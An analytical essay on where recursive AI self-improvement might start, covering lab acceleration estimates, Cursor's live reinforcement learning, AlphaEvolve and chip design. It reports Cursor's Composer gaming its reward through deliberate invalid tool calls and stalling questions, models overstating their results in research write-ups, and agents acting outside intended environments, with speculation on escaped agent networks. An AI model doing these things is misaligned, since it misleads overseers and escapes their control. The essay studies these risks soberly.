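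In May 2026, METR criticised an Anthropic risk report from February that relied partly on a staff survey. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later tests of the model had provided better evidence.

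The March poll also depended on people imagining how much they would have done without AI. An experiment avoids this by timing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR ran one with software developers in early 2025 and found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

That result is now old, and METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. But its newer data are only very weak evidence of how much, because the best method for measuring the speed-up has become less reliable. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who had several agents running at once.

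### How much faster AI progresses at Anthropic

In another risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company was less confident than before because its models were approaching the top scores on its most concrete tests.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less reassuring, with Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section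 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but says Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

METR published a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day, 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

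This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, because the main evidence is an index of benchmark scores. METR analysed the index in several ways:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

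METR says the figure may be lower with all developers included because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution, so AI would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2 if the pace rose to 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if it tripled.

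A speed-up of 1.7 is much smaller than the staff's fourfold estimate, but both could be roughly right. If labour again counts for one-third of research, researchers working four times as fast would speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.6. Neither number is precise, so the close match may be luck.

The 80% is the least certain part of METR's result, because progress can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies introduced these models in 2024, when AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that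 faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would especially help show whether the software loop can sustain itself. METR says much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way.

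Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Salvaggio makes a different objection, that benchmarks consist largely of the easily checked tasks that companies now train models on, so scores could rise quickly while other abilities lag behind. This is a good reason not to repeat the looser version of the claim in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as quickly. The objection applies more strongly to deciding what to research than to easily checked parts of AI research,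 such as making training code run faster.

### Google DeepMind found no acceleration

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

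In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

These statements can be reconciled. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, maintaining the same pace of progress takes more effort. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in progress, without making the index rise faster. A company can also release models more often without increasing the total improvement each year. Kavukcuoglu's remark is evidence that Google DeepMind finds AI useful in research, but it doesn't show that the October measurement was wrong.

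The disagreement between the two companies is harder to explain. AI writes most of the code at both, so if that were enough to double the pace of progress, Google DeepMind should have noticed the doubling too. Anthropic may let AI do more of the research, or may have fewer other bottlenecks. The two indexes may also measure different abilities, or Anthropic's older scores may make its recent progress look too fast. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits several of these explanations. An outside assessment of Google DeepMind using METR's methods would help a lot in choosing between them.

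Even the Anthropic result falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI aren't yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

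### What AI can do by itself

Whether the self-improvement loop gets much stronger depends largely on the work people still do. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Tests of AI working alone show more clearly what it still lacks.

AI is already very good at improving something when it has a clear score. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

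Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

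Inventing a good training method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked models to match the gains from a recent human paper they had never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains an AI to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

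This test is demanding because it compares AI with a human idea that worked well enough to publish, and it covers only one method. Most human ideas don't work that well, and a typical research team with the same budget might also have fallen short. But the exaggerated write-ups are a serious problem for a loop that is supposed to run without people, because if an automated researcher passes on an improvement that isn't real, the next round of research will build on it.

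In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents even less guidance. They took two research questions from unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and draw conclusions without seeing the papers, and those researchers then judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both studies. Salvaggio recounts that the agents didn't use feedback well and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

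Two studies are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that an agent can write and run an experiment correctly and still choose one that doesn't answer the question. If people have to catch this mistake every time, they will remain a bottleneck however fast agents write code.

There is some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, then compared the model's answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, these results don't show that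 Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative than the 64% itself, though both depend on Claude judging the answers fairly.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up progress even without much better judgement, because most advances come from trying things, fixing what breaks and trying again. That may be true, and it would explain how Anthropic's work could speed up while its AI still fails at open-ended research. But each researcher would then have to direct more and more work, and checking it could become the bottleneck.

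### How much progress comes from software

A faster software loop matters more if software accounts for most of the improvement in AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high.

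If Kaplan is right, the share of progress that comes from bigger training runs is smaller than the half assumed in the earlier example, and nearly all of the 10% speed-up in software would carry over to AI progress as a whole. That would make software research a stronger candidate for where recursive self-improvement starts, because a company could make large gains without waiting for a new generation of chips.

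But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, even if the final model takes less computing power to train than outsiders thought. Anthropic's recent gains also came while people were directing the research and the industry was still adding chips. Those gains are good evidence that the first strong acceleration could begin in software, but much weaker evidence that it could continue on software alone.

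## Cloud deployments as the starting place

The copies of a model that do research for an AI company mostly run in the same kind of data centre as the copies that answer customers' questions. Saying that self-improvement is starting "in the cloud" therefore identifies only where the models run, not whether it is starting in research or in customer deployments.

### Internal and public deployment

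A company deploys a model internally when its own staff use it, and publicly when customers can use it. Chan and colleagues write that companies use the systems that matter for automating AI research internally first, and that a lot of automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. This automation is still part of the software loop, and the cloud is only where it runs.

Public deployment gives a company the reactions of a very large number of users and the tools that outsiders build around its models, neither of which it can easily produce itself. But chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time, and a model for the public needs more testing than one for the company's researchers. By the time the public gets a model, it may already have been speeding up its developer's research for weeks or months. Recursive self-improvement is therefore unlikely to start in public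 deployment unless public use improves models in ways that internal research can't.

### Learning from use

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, retrains models several times a day on data from live use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next action and displays a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turned these choices into rewards for reinforcement learning.

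Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training the model to earn more reward therefore teaches it to hold back its weaker guesses. Cursor's real formula also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other parts of the code.

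The training method needs data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond to it. When the team described the system, this took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in each two-hour cycle. Most other developers released a new model only every few months.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of programming, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They saw far fewer bad ones, which improved the product, but learning when not to make a suggestion doesn't make a model much better at designing AI.

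Cursor later used the same approach on Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it if the results are good.

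Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but a five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If each update made a model 0.1% better and the gains compounded, it would be almost six times as good after a year.

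There is no evidence that the gains compound like this. The share of edits that survive can't exceed 100%, and the Composer team doesn't say how many updates the 2.28% gain took. Ord shows that short cycles can't make up for gains that shrink too quickly. If the first update adds ten points to a score, the next adds five and the next 2.5, the total never passes 20, even if an update arrives every second. If the gains shrink more slowly, with the nth update adding 10/n points (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the total has no limit. Telling which pattern a system follows requires data on the gain from each update over a long series, which Cursor hasn't published.

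Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor originally threw away examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the bad reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed and changed the reward, or the amount of editing would have fallen steeply.

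Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. That is probably right for faults that people notice. But engineers had to find and fix both of these problems, so the loop can't yet run safely without engineers.

A more basic difficulty is that better agents may slow the loop down. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but the team expects future agents to work in the background for hours. If a task took a week, Cursor could release more than thirty versions before the user judged the first one's work. It would then have to wait longer between updates or train on what older versions had done, which the team says is harder and more likely to go wrong. Feedback on a finished task should at least be clearer than feedback on a single edit.

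Users can also teach a model only what they can judge. A programmer can tell whether a bug has gone away, but not whether a new training method will produce a smarter model next year. Everyday use should make AI better at everyday coding, and since AI research involves a lot of coding, some of this benefit will reach the software loop. Learning from use would therefore help AI research, but it is unlikely to start an explosion by itself.

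Later versions of Composer support the same conclusion. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor attributes the model's improvements to more training, more complex training environments and new learning methods. The model was also built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Live use may have helped, but much of the model's ability came from Moonshot's training run.

When an AI system learns from use, users supply the data but one company changes the weights, so the work of improvement doesn't spread across the users' computers. Eric Drexler described this tendency towards centralisation in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2019. A self-driving car developer with a large fleet can pool data from millions of miles of driving each day, far more than a rival with a few cars can collect.

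### AI that improves the servers it runs on

AI can also get more work out of the servers themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a good test of how much more, because Google has used its results across its data centres and measured some of the gains.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to improve programs. An engineer supplies a program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then gives language models earlier versions and their scores, and the models propose edits. The 2025 system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, to produce many proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro, a stronger one, to produce occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve runs each new version on easy tests before harder ones, and stores the results. It keeps a varied collection of programs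 as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a single idea.

Google first applied this to Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. When a machine runs out of memory before its processor is fully used, the remaining processor capacity goes unused because no other job fits. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for ranking the machines that could take each job. The evaluator was a simulator that used past workloads, and Google then checked the winning rule on recent workloads not used in the search. The rule is a few lines long, so engineers can read and debug it.

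Another task was to speed up a kernel (a small program that runs directly on the chip) that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel multiplies large grids of numbers by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the grids and details of the chip. AlphaEvolve also worked on the code for attention, the central calculation in a transformer, and on a circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's AI chip.

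| What AlphaEvolve changed | Measured gain | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Recovers 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet | Google can't recover more capacity than was stranded |
| Tile sizes in a training kernel | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini training time 1% shorter | The kernel takes up only a small part of training |
| Attention code for one model in use | 32% faster, and 15% faster for the steps around it | The model also spends time on other calculations |
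| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | No separate figure | Standard design tools later found the same improvement |

The kernel result shows why a large improvement to one part of a system can have little effect on the whole. A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If this shortened training by 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of training time, so even if AlphaEvolve made it run instantly, training would be only about 5% shorter.

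Google says the new scheduling rule "continuously recovers" 0.7% of its computing resources, which means the saving stays at 0.7% rather than growing over time.

Suppose Google could use all the recovered capacity for training. Together with the 1% cut in training time, this would let the same machines do about 1.017 times as much training (1.007/0.99). Google would need 41 rounds of improvements that size to double its effective compute. Novikov and colleagues say improvements take "on the order of months" to feed into the next AlphaEvolve. At one round every three months, the doubling would take about ten years. If each round also sped up the next in proportion to the extra computing power, it would still take more than seven years.

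By comparison, software progress has recently doubled training efficiency in about 4.5 months. To match that, AlphaEvolve would have to find another 1.7% about every three days. It also couldn't keep finding these gains in the same places, because Google can't recover the same stranded capacity twice.

These calculations could underestimate AlphaEvolve's effect if Google can use it on thousands of programs at once. Novikov and colleagues report that it cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the public announcement, puts the original time at weeks, so the exact saving is unclear, though large either way. AlphaEvolve also worked better with stronger language models, so a better Gemini could produce a better AlphaEvolve, which would make the next Gemini cheaper to train.

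Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, describes the system as still a regular tool for designing Google's next TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary data writes in Spanner, one of Google's databases, by 20%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain may be so much bigger than Google's because Google's engineers had already heavily optimised their own code.

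The update shows that AlphaEvolve can keep finding improvements, but Google DeepMind didn't give a new total for the savings across its fleet or in Gemini's training. Google Cloud advertises the system to customers with the original figures of 0.7%, 23% and 1%. A 20% saving on one database operation can't simply be added to a saving on all of Google's computing. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that its AI progress had not significantly sped up, which also suggests that the combined effect is still modest.

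The main limit on AlphaEvolve is that it needs an automatic evaluator. Timing a kernel is quick and takes little compute, but finding out whether a training method produces a better frontier model may require training one. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future language models to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves through long searches. This could improve the models' abilities as well as their running costs, and it might allow much larger gains than better scheduling can. But it would be model research, and so part of the software loop.

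### Many agents and no single site

A more radical possibility is that self-improvement starts among deployed agents that belong to many people. One agent might write a useful tool and share it, and other agents might use it to write better ones. The models, tools and computing power would come from different owners, and no company would have to plan the process or train a new model.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), by three members of a Google research team, argues that the next explosion will be "plural, social" and closely tied to people, rather than a single mind improving itself. It says that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing and bureaucracy let institutions manage things that no individual understood, such as the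 grain accounts of ancient Sumer, which even the scribes who kept them could not fully understand.

Evans and colleagues also cite their own study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. While working on hard problems, the models produced something like a debate between different points of view, although nobody had trained them to do so. The models became more accurate when the researchers encouraged this. Evans and colleagues expect groups of agents to go much further. An agent with a difficult task could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results, and each copy could do the same. They see early signs of this in OpenClaw, a platform for agents that stay on a user's computer, and Moltbook, a social network for agents.

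This is a good argument that a group of agents can outperform one agent, but a much weaker one that the group would improve itself. In the example Evans and colleagues give, the extra copies disappear once they have solved the problem. The next group will start from a higher level only if something preserves what the first group learned, such as a shared tool, a written record or new weights. Evans and colleagues give no growth rate or measured gain from one group to the next. They write that the explosion "is already here" in a sense, but they mean something much broader than a rapid acceleration of AI progress. Their historical examples aren't evidence of rapid improvement either, since language and writing developed over a very long time.

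Drexler explains in more detail how AI could improve without a self-improving agent. He wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* between 2016 and 2018, when most AI systems did one kind of job, such as translation or image recognition. He expected AI to grow into a set of "comprehensive AI services", each with a limited task, and some would develop new services. One might suggest designs, another might test them and a third might study feedback from users.

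Drexler starts from the premise that AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the tasks in AI research that machines can't yet do. Each advance speeds up the remaining work, although no system rewrites itself. In his words, "stable systems build stable systems". He thought people would still have to supply fundamental ideas for some time, and that AI could speed up progress well before it did everything.

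Much of this fits how AI companies now work, with teams of agents that each do part of the research. General models have taken over many jobs that needed separate systems when Drexler wrote, but developers still mostly keep a model's training separate from its use. Cursor's five-hour updates narrow this gap, though the company still tests each version before releasing it.

A company could run thousands of Drexler's services in one data centre, so self-improvement without a single agent could still happen at a single site. Drexler expected many groups to be capable of AI research, but also wrote that faster progress could strongly concentrate AI capabilities. His argument applies equally to a self-improvement loop inside one company and to one spread around the world.

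### Would the growth be local?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias, starting in late 2008. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they also held a live debate in 2011, and a book of the exchange appeared in 2013. "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in an AI's abilities.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky as expecting a "fast, local increase in capability". By fast he meant weeks or hours, and he expected the result to be an AI far smarter than anything else. This is usually pictured as a brain in a box in a basement. Hanson thought growth came from many innovations, most of them small. *Tracing the steps* quotes him as saying that the major story of civilisation is "the steady, gradual growth".

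Their disagreement depends a lot on how quickly others can copy an improvement. Suppose one company's AI gets 10% better every month and its competitors are always six months behind. The leader's AI will then be about 1.8 times as good as theirs. At 50% a month with the same delay, it will be more than 11 times as good. But if competitors can copy everything within a month, it will be at most 1.5 times as good, even at the faster rate. Growth can therefore be fast without being local if improvements spread quickly.

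Public deployment helps competitors catch up, because they can study the product and use it in their own work. But the company also learns from its users' data, which it doesn't have to share. Internal deployment gives competitors much less to copy, so a self-improvement loop that starts inside a company is more likely to stay there for a while.

Today's AI industry doesn't look much like what either Yudkowsky or Hanson pictured. Frontier research takes enormous data centres and a worldwide supply of parts, so it is far from Yudkowsky's project in a basement. But a small number of companies do most of it and can keep their best methods secret, so it isn't the broad, shared growth that Hanson had in mind either. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be emulated brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says this has made his position less relevant as machine learning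 has advanced faster than brain emulation, and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the case for gradual growth in 2018.

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) returns to the basement scenario, describing a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in a very short time. If that were possible on modest hardware, self-improvement could start almost anywhere, and the locations of big data centres wouldn't help predict where. Current AI gives little support to this scenario, because the best models and the research behind them need so much computing power, but that doesn't rule out a new method that needs far less.

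### What agents can improve outside a company

Most public agents can't change the weights of the model they run on, but they can rewrite the harness. Ord estimates that one cycle of rewriting the harness can take seconds, compared with months for a cycle that improves training.

But Ord expects such a loop to run out of easy gains soon, because the agent redesigns only the harness, which is a tiny part of what makes AI good at research, while the model stays the same. He doesn't test this judgement. It seems right, although a good harness might still produce one large gain, and improvements to shared tools could take longer to run out than improvements to instructions that a single agent writes for itself.

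To get further, the agents would have to change a model. They could do this with an open model, since anyone can download the weights and train them further, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. They would need training data, a reliable way to test the results and a lot of computing power.

Computers scattered across the internet are also worse for this than the same number in one building. *What is being improved in recursive self improvement?*, a question on a forum, points to two reasons. One is Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when more machines share it. If 5% of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of machines can make the job go more than 20 times as fast. The other is distance, because machines that are farther apart wait longer for each other's results. Agents could avoid some of this by choosing work that divides easily, such as testing many separate tools,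 but training a large model is harder to divide.

Chan and colleagues report that agents have sometimes acted outside the environments their developers intended. OpenAI later announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access. Because agents can act outside their intended environments, a self-improvement loop might start outside a developer's own systems without anyone setting it up on purpose. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running beyond their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain.

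Agents that got out would still need chips to improve themselves, whether by training a better model or by running more copies, and AI companies would have far more chips. OpenAI's restriction closes one way out during training, but many agents in public use need the internet to do their jobs. A loop among those agents would probably start with weaker models and less computing power than a loop inside a leading company. It would also be much harder to stop, because a company can shut down its own servers but not copies of an open model on thousands of other people's machines.

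## Chip design and chip factories

Every self-improvement loop runs on chips. The oldest mathematical model of self-improvement through hardware dates from 1985. Computing had been getting exponentially cheaper for decades, a form of Moore's law, because researchers kept finding ways to build better machines. The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled what would happen if AI did that research while running on the machines it improved.

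### Researchers who run on their own chips

Ord gives a simplified version of the model. Chips double in speed every two years, and AI takes over all the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, so after four years the chips would be infinitely fast.

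Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a slower trend, with the cost of computing halving every four years, and assumed that human computer scientists would keep working alongside the AI. Let c be the size of the whole research community, people and AI together, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

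R is the yearly budget for AI researchers, so the first equation makes the community grow faster as computing gets cheaper. The second equation makes the percentage growth in computing power per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, so computing power per dollar doubles every four years if the human scientists work alone.

If R is 1, a year's budget at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years. A hundredfold cut in the budget makes the wait less than five times as long, because cheaper computing offsets much of the cut.

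Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but he expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven-year case. He also pointed out that the model needs a steady supply of radically new technologies, such as the transistors that replaced vacuum tubes. Sandberg (2009) argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that an infinity in a growth model usually marks the point where some neglected factor becomes dominant.

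The roboticist Hans Moravec wanted to know how much of this depended on chips improving exponentially. In the first model of Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies the speed of computers, V, so V = e^W. Moravec soon decided that this was too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He then tried a much weaker assumption, in which the power of each computer grows only in proportion to knowledge, and so does the number of computers. Total computing power is then V = W². If people and computers both add to knowledge,

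dW/dt = V + 1

and W still reaches infinity in a finite time. If V is merely equal to W, growth is only exponential.

Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) found that a power only slightly above 1 is enough for an explosion, though the explosion comes later. If x grows at the rate x^1.1, it reaches infinity at time 10, and if it grows at the rate x^1.01, at time 100. The earlier example with V = W² combines better computers with more of them, so it joins the chip technology loop to the chip production loop. Together the two loops explode, though neither would alone.

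None of these models includes manufacturing. In Ord's version the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, but nobody can manufacture a new generation of chips that quickly. If research takes one of the original two years and speeds up as the chips do, while manufacturing takes the other year and doesn't speed up, the doublings take 24 months, 18 months, 15 months and so on, but never less than a year. Ten doublings then take about 12 years, compared with 4 in the simplified model and 20 if nothing had sped up. Ord also notes that keeping Moore's law going has taken more and more researchers and money, which the simplified model ignores.

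### From a specification to a working chip

How much manufacturing slows the loop depends on how long each step takes. A company first chooses the chip's architecture, meaning its main calculating units, its memory and the connections between them. Engineers describe the circuits in code, check the code, and turn it into a physical layout. They then send the finished design to the factory, a step called tape-out.

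虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese overview of AI chip design, puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months and reports that AI is shortening it to less than a year. Manufacturing then adds more time. An advanced silicon wafer typically spends about three months or more in the factory, and a company needs a large stock of chips before they add much to its computing power. Forethought estimates "many months" for this, plus further months if the chip needs a new manufacturing technology.

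| Step | What happens | Time | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the main units, memory and connections | Months to years | Helps compare options, but people usually write the specification |
| Circuit code | Engineers describe each circuit in a programming language | Part of the 18 to 24 months | Writes circuits and improves existing ones |
| Verification | Engineers check that the circuits meet the specification | Part of the 18 to 24 months | Writes and runs tests |
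| Layout | Engineers decide where the components and wires go | Weeks or months for one major stage | Places large components in hours |
| Manufacturing and installation | A factory prints, packages and tests the chips, and staff install them in servers | Many months | Helps write the software that runs on the new chips |

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, suggests how fast a team can now work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) puts the time from hiring the first staff in mid-2024 to tape-out at about 16 months, which it calls extremely fast. 虎嗅网 gives about nine months, probably counting from a later starting point. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) says OpenAI halved the typical development time. OpenAI published its first test results in August 2026, nine or ten months after tape-out on Shan and colleagues' timetable.

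Those figures allow a rough estimate of how much time faster design could save. If design takes 21 months and everything afterwards takes nine, a new chip takes 30 months. Halving the design time would cut the total to 19.5 months, making the cycle about 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI could do the whole design in two weeks, the chip would take 9.5 months, making the cycle about three times as fast.

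Faster design should also make each generation of chips better, as well as earlier. Architects normally have to guess what kind of AI models people will be running when a chip comes out. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that AI could compare thousands of candidate architectures in weeks, so that engineers could fit a chip to current models instead of forecasts, although they would still have to anticipate how models will change while the chip is being manufactured.

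### AlphaChip and its critics

AlphaChip, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, is the best-known example of AI laying out the chips that AI runs on. It treats layout as a game. Starting from an empty grid, it places large components such as memory arrays one at a time, and another program fits groups of smaller components around them. Google trains AlphaChip by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for shorter wires and less crowding, and uses parts of older chips for training before giving it a new one. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, it takes hours to produce a layout that would take people weeks or months.

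Google has used AlphaChip more with each generation of its TPUs. The TPU v5e had 10 blocks with AlphaChip layouts, the v5p had 15, and Trillium, the sixth generation, had 25. Google also used seven AlphaChip layouts in Axion, a general-purpose processor. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own chips.

Other chip researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. The main critique is *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's original tests, human experts did better than AlphaChip, and so did simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that tries random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it accepts.

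In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie and Mirhoseini, who had led the original work, and Dean replied that the critics hadn't run AlphaChip properly. They objected that the critics gave AlphaChip no practice on other chips, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience, stopped training too early, and tested it on designs for older manufacturing processes. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without practice to come close to what it could do in six hours with it.

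Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests with more modern designs, about ten times as many programs collecting experience as before, and twice the recommended amount of training. They also used a version of AlphaChip that Google had already trained on 20 TPU blocks. Human experts and simulated annealing still did better, with much less computing power. As of November 2025, the critics knew of no outsiders who had published a successful reproduction of Google's original results.

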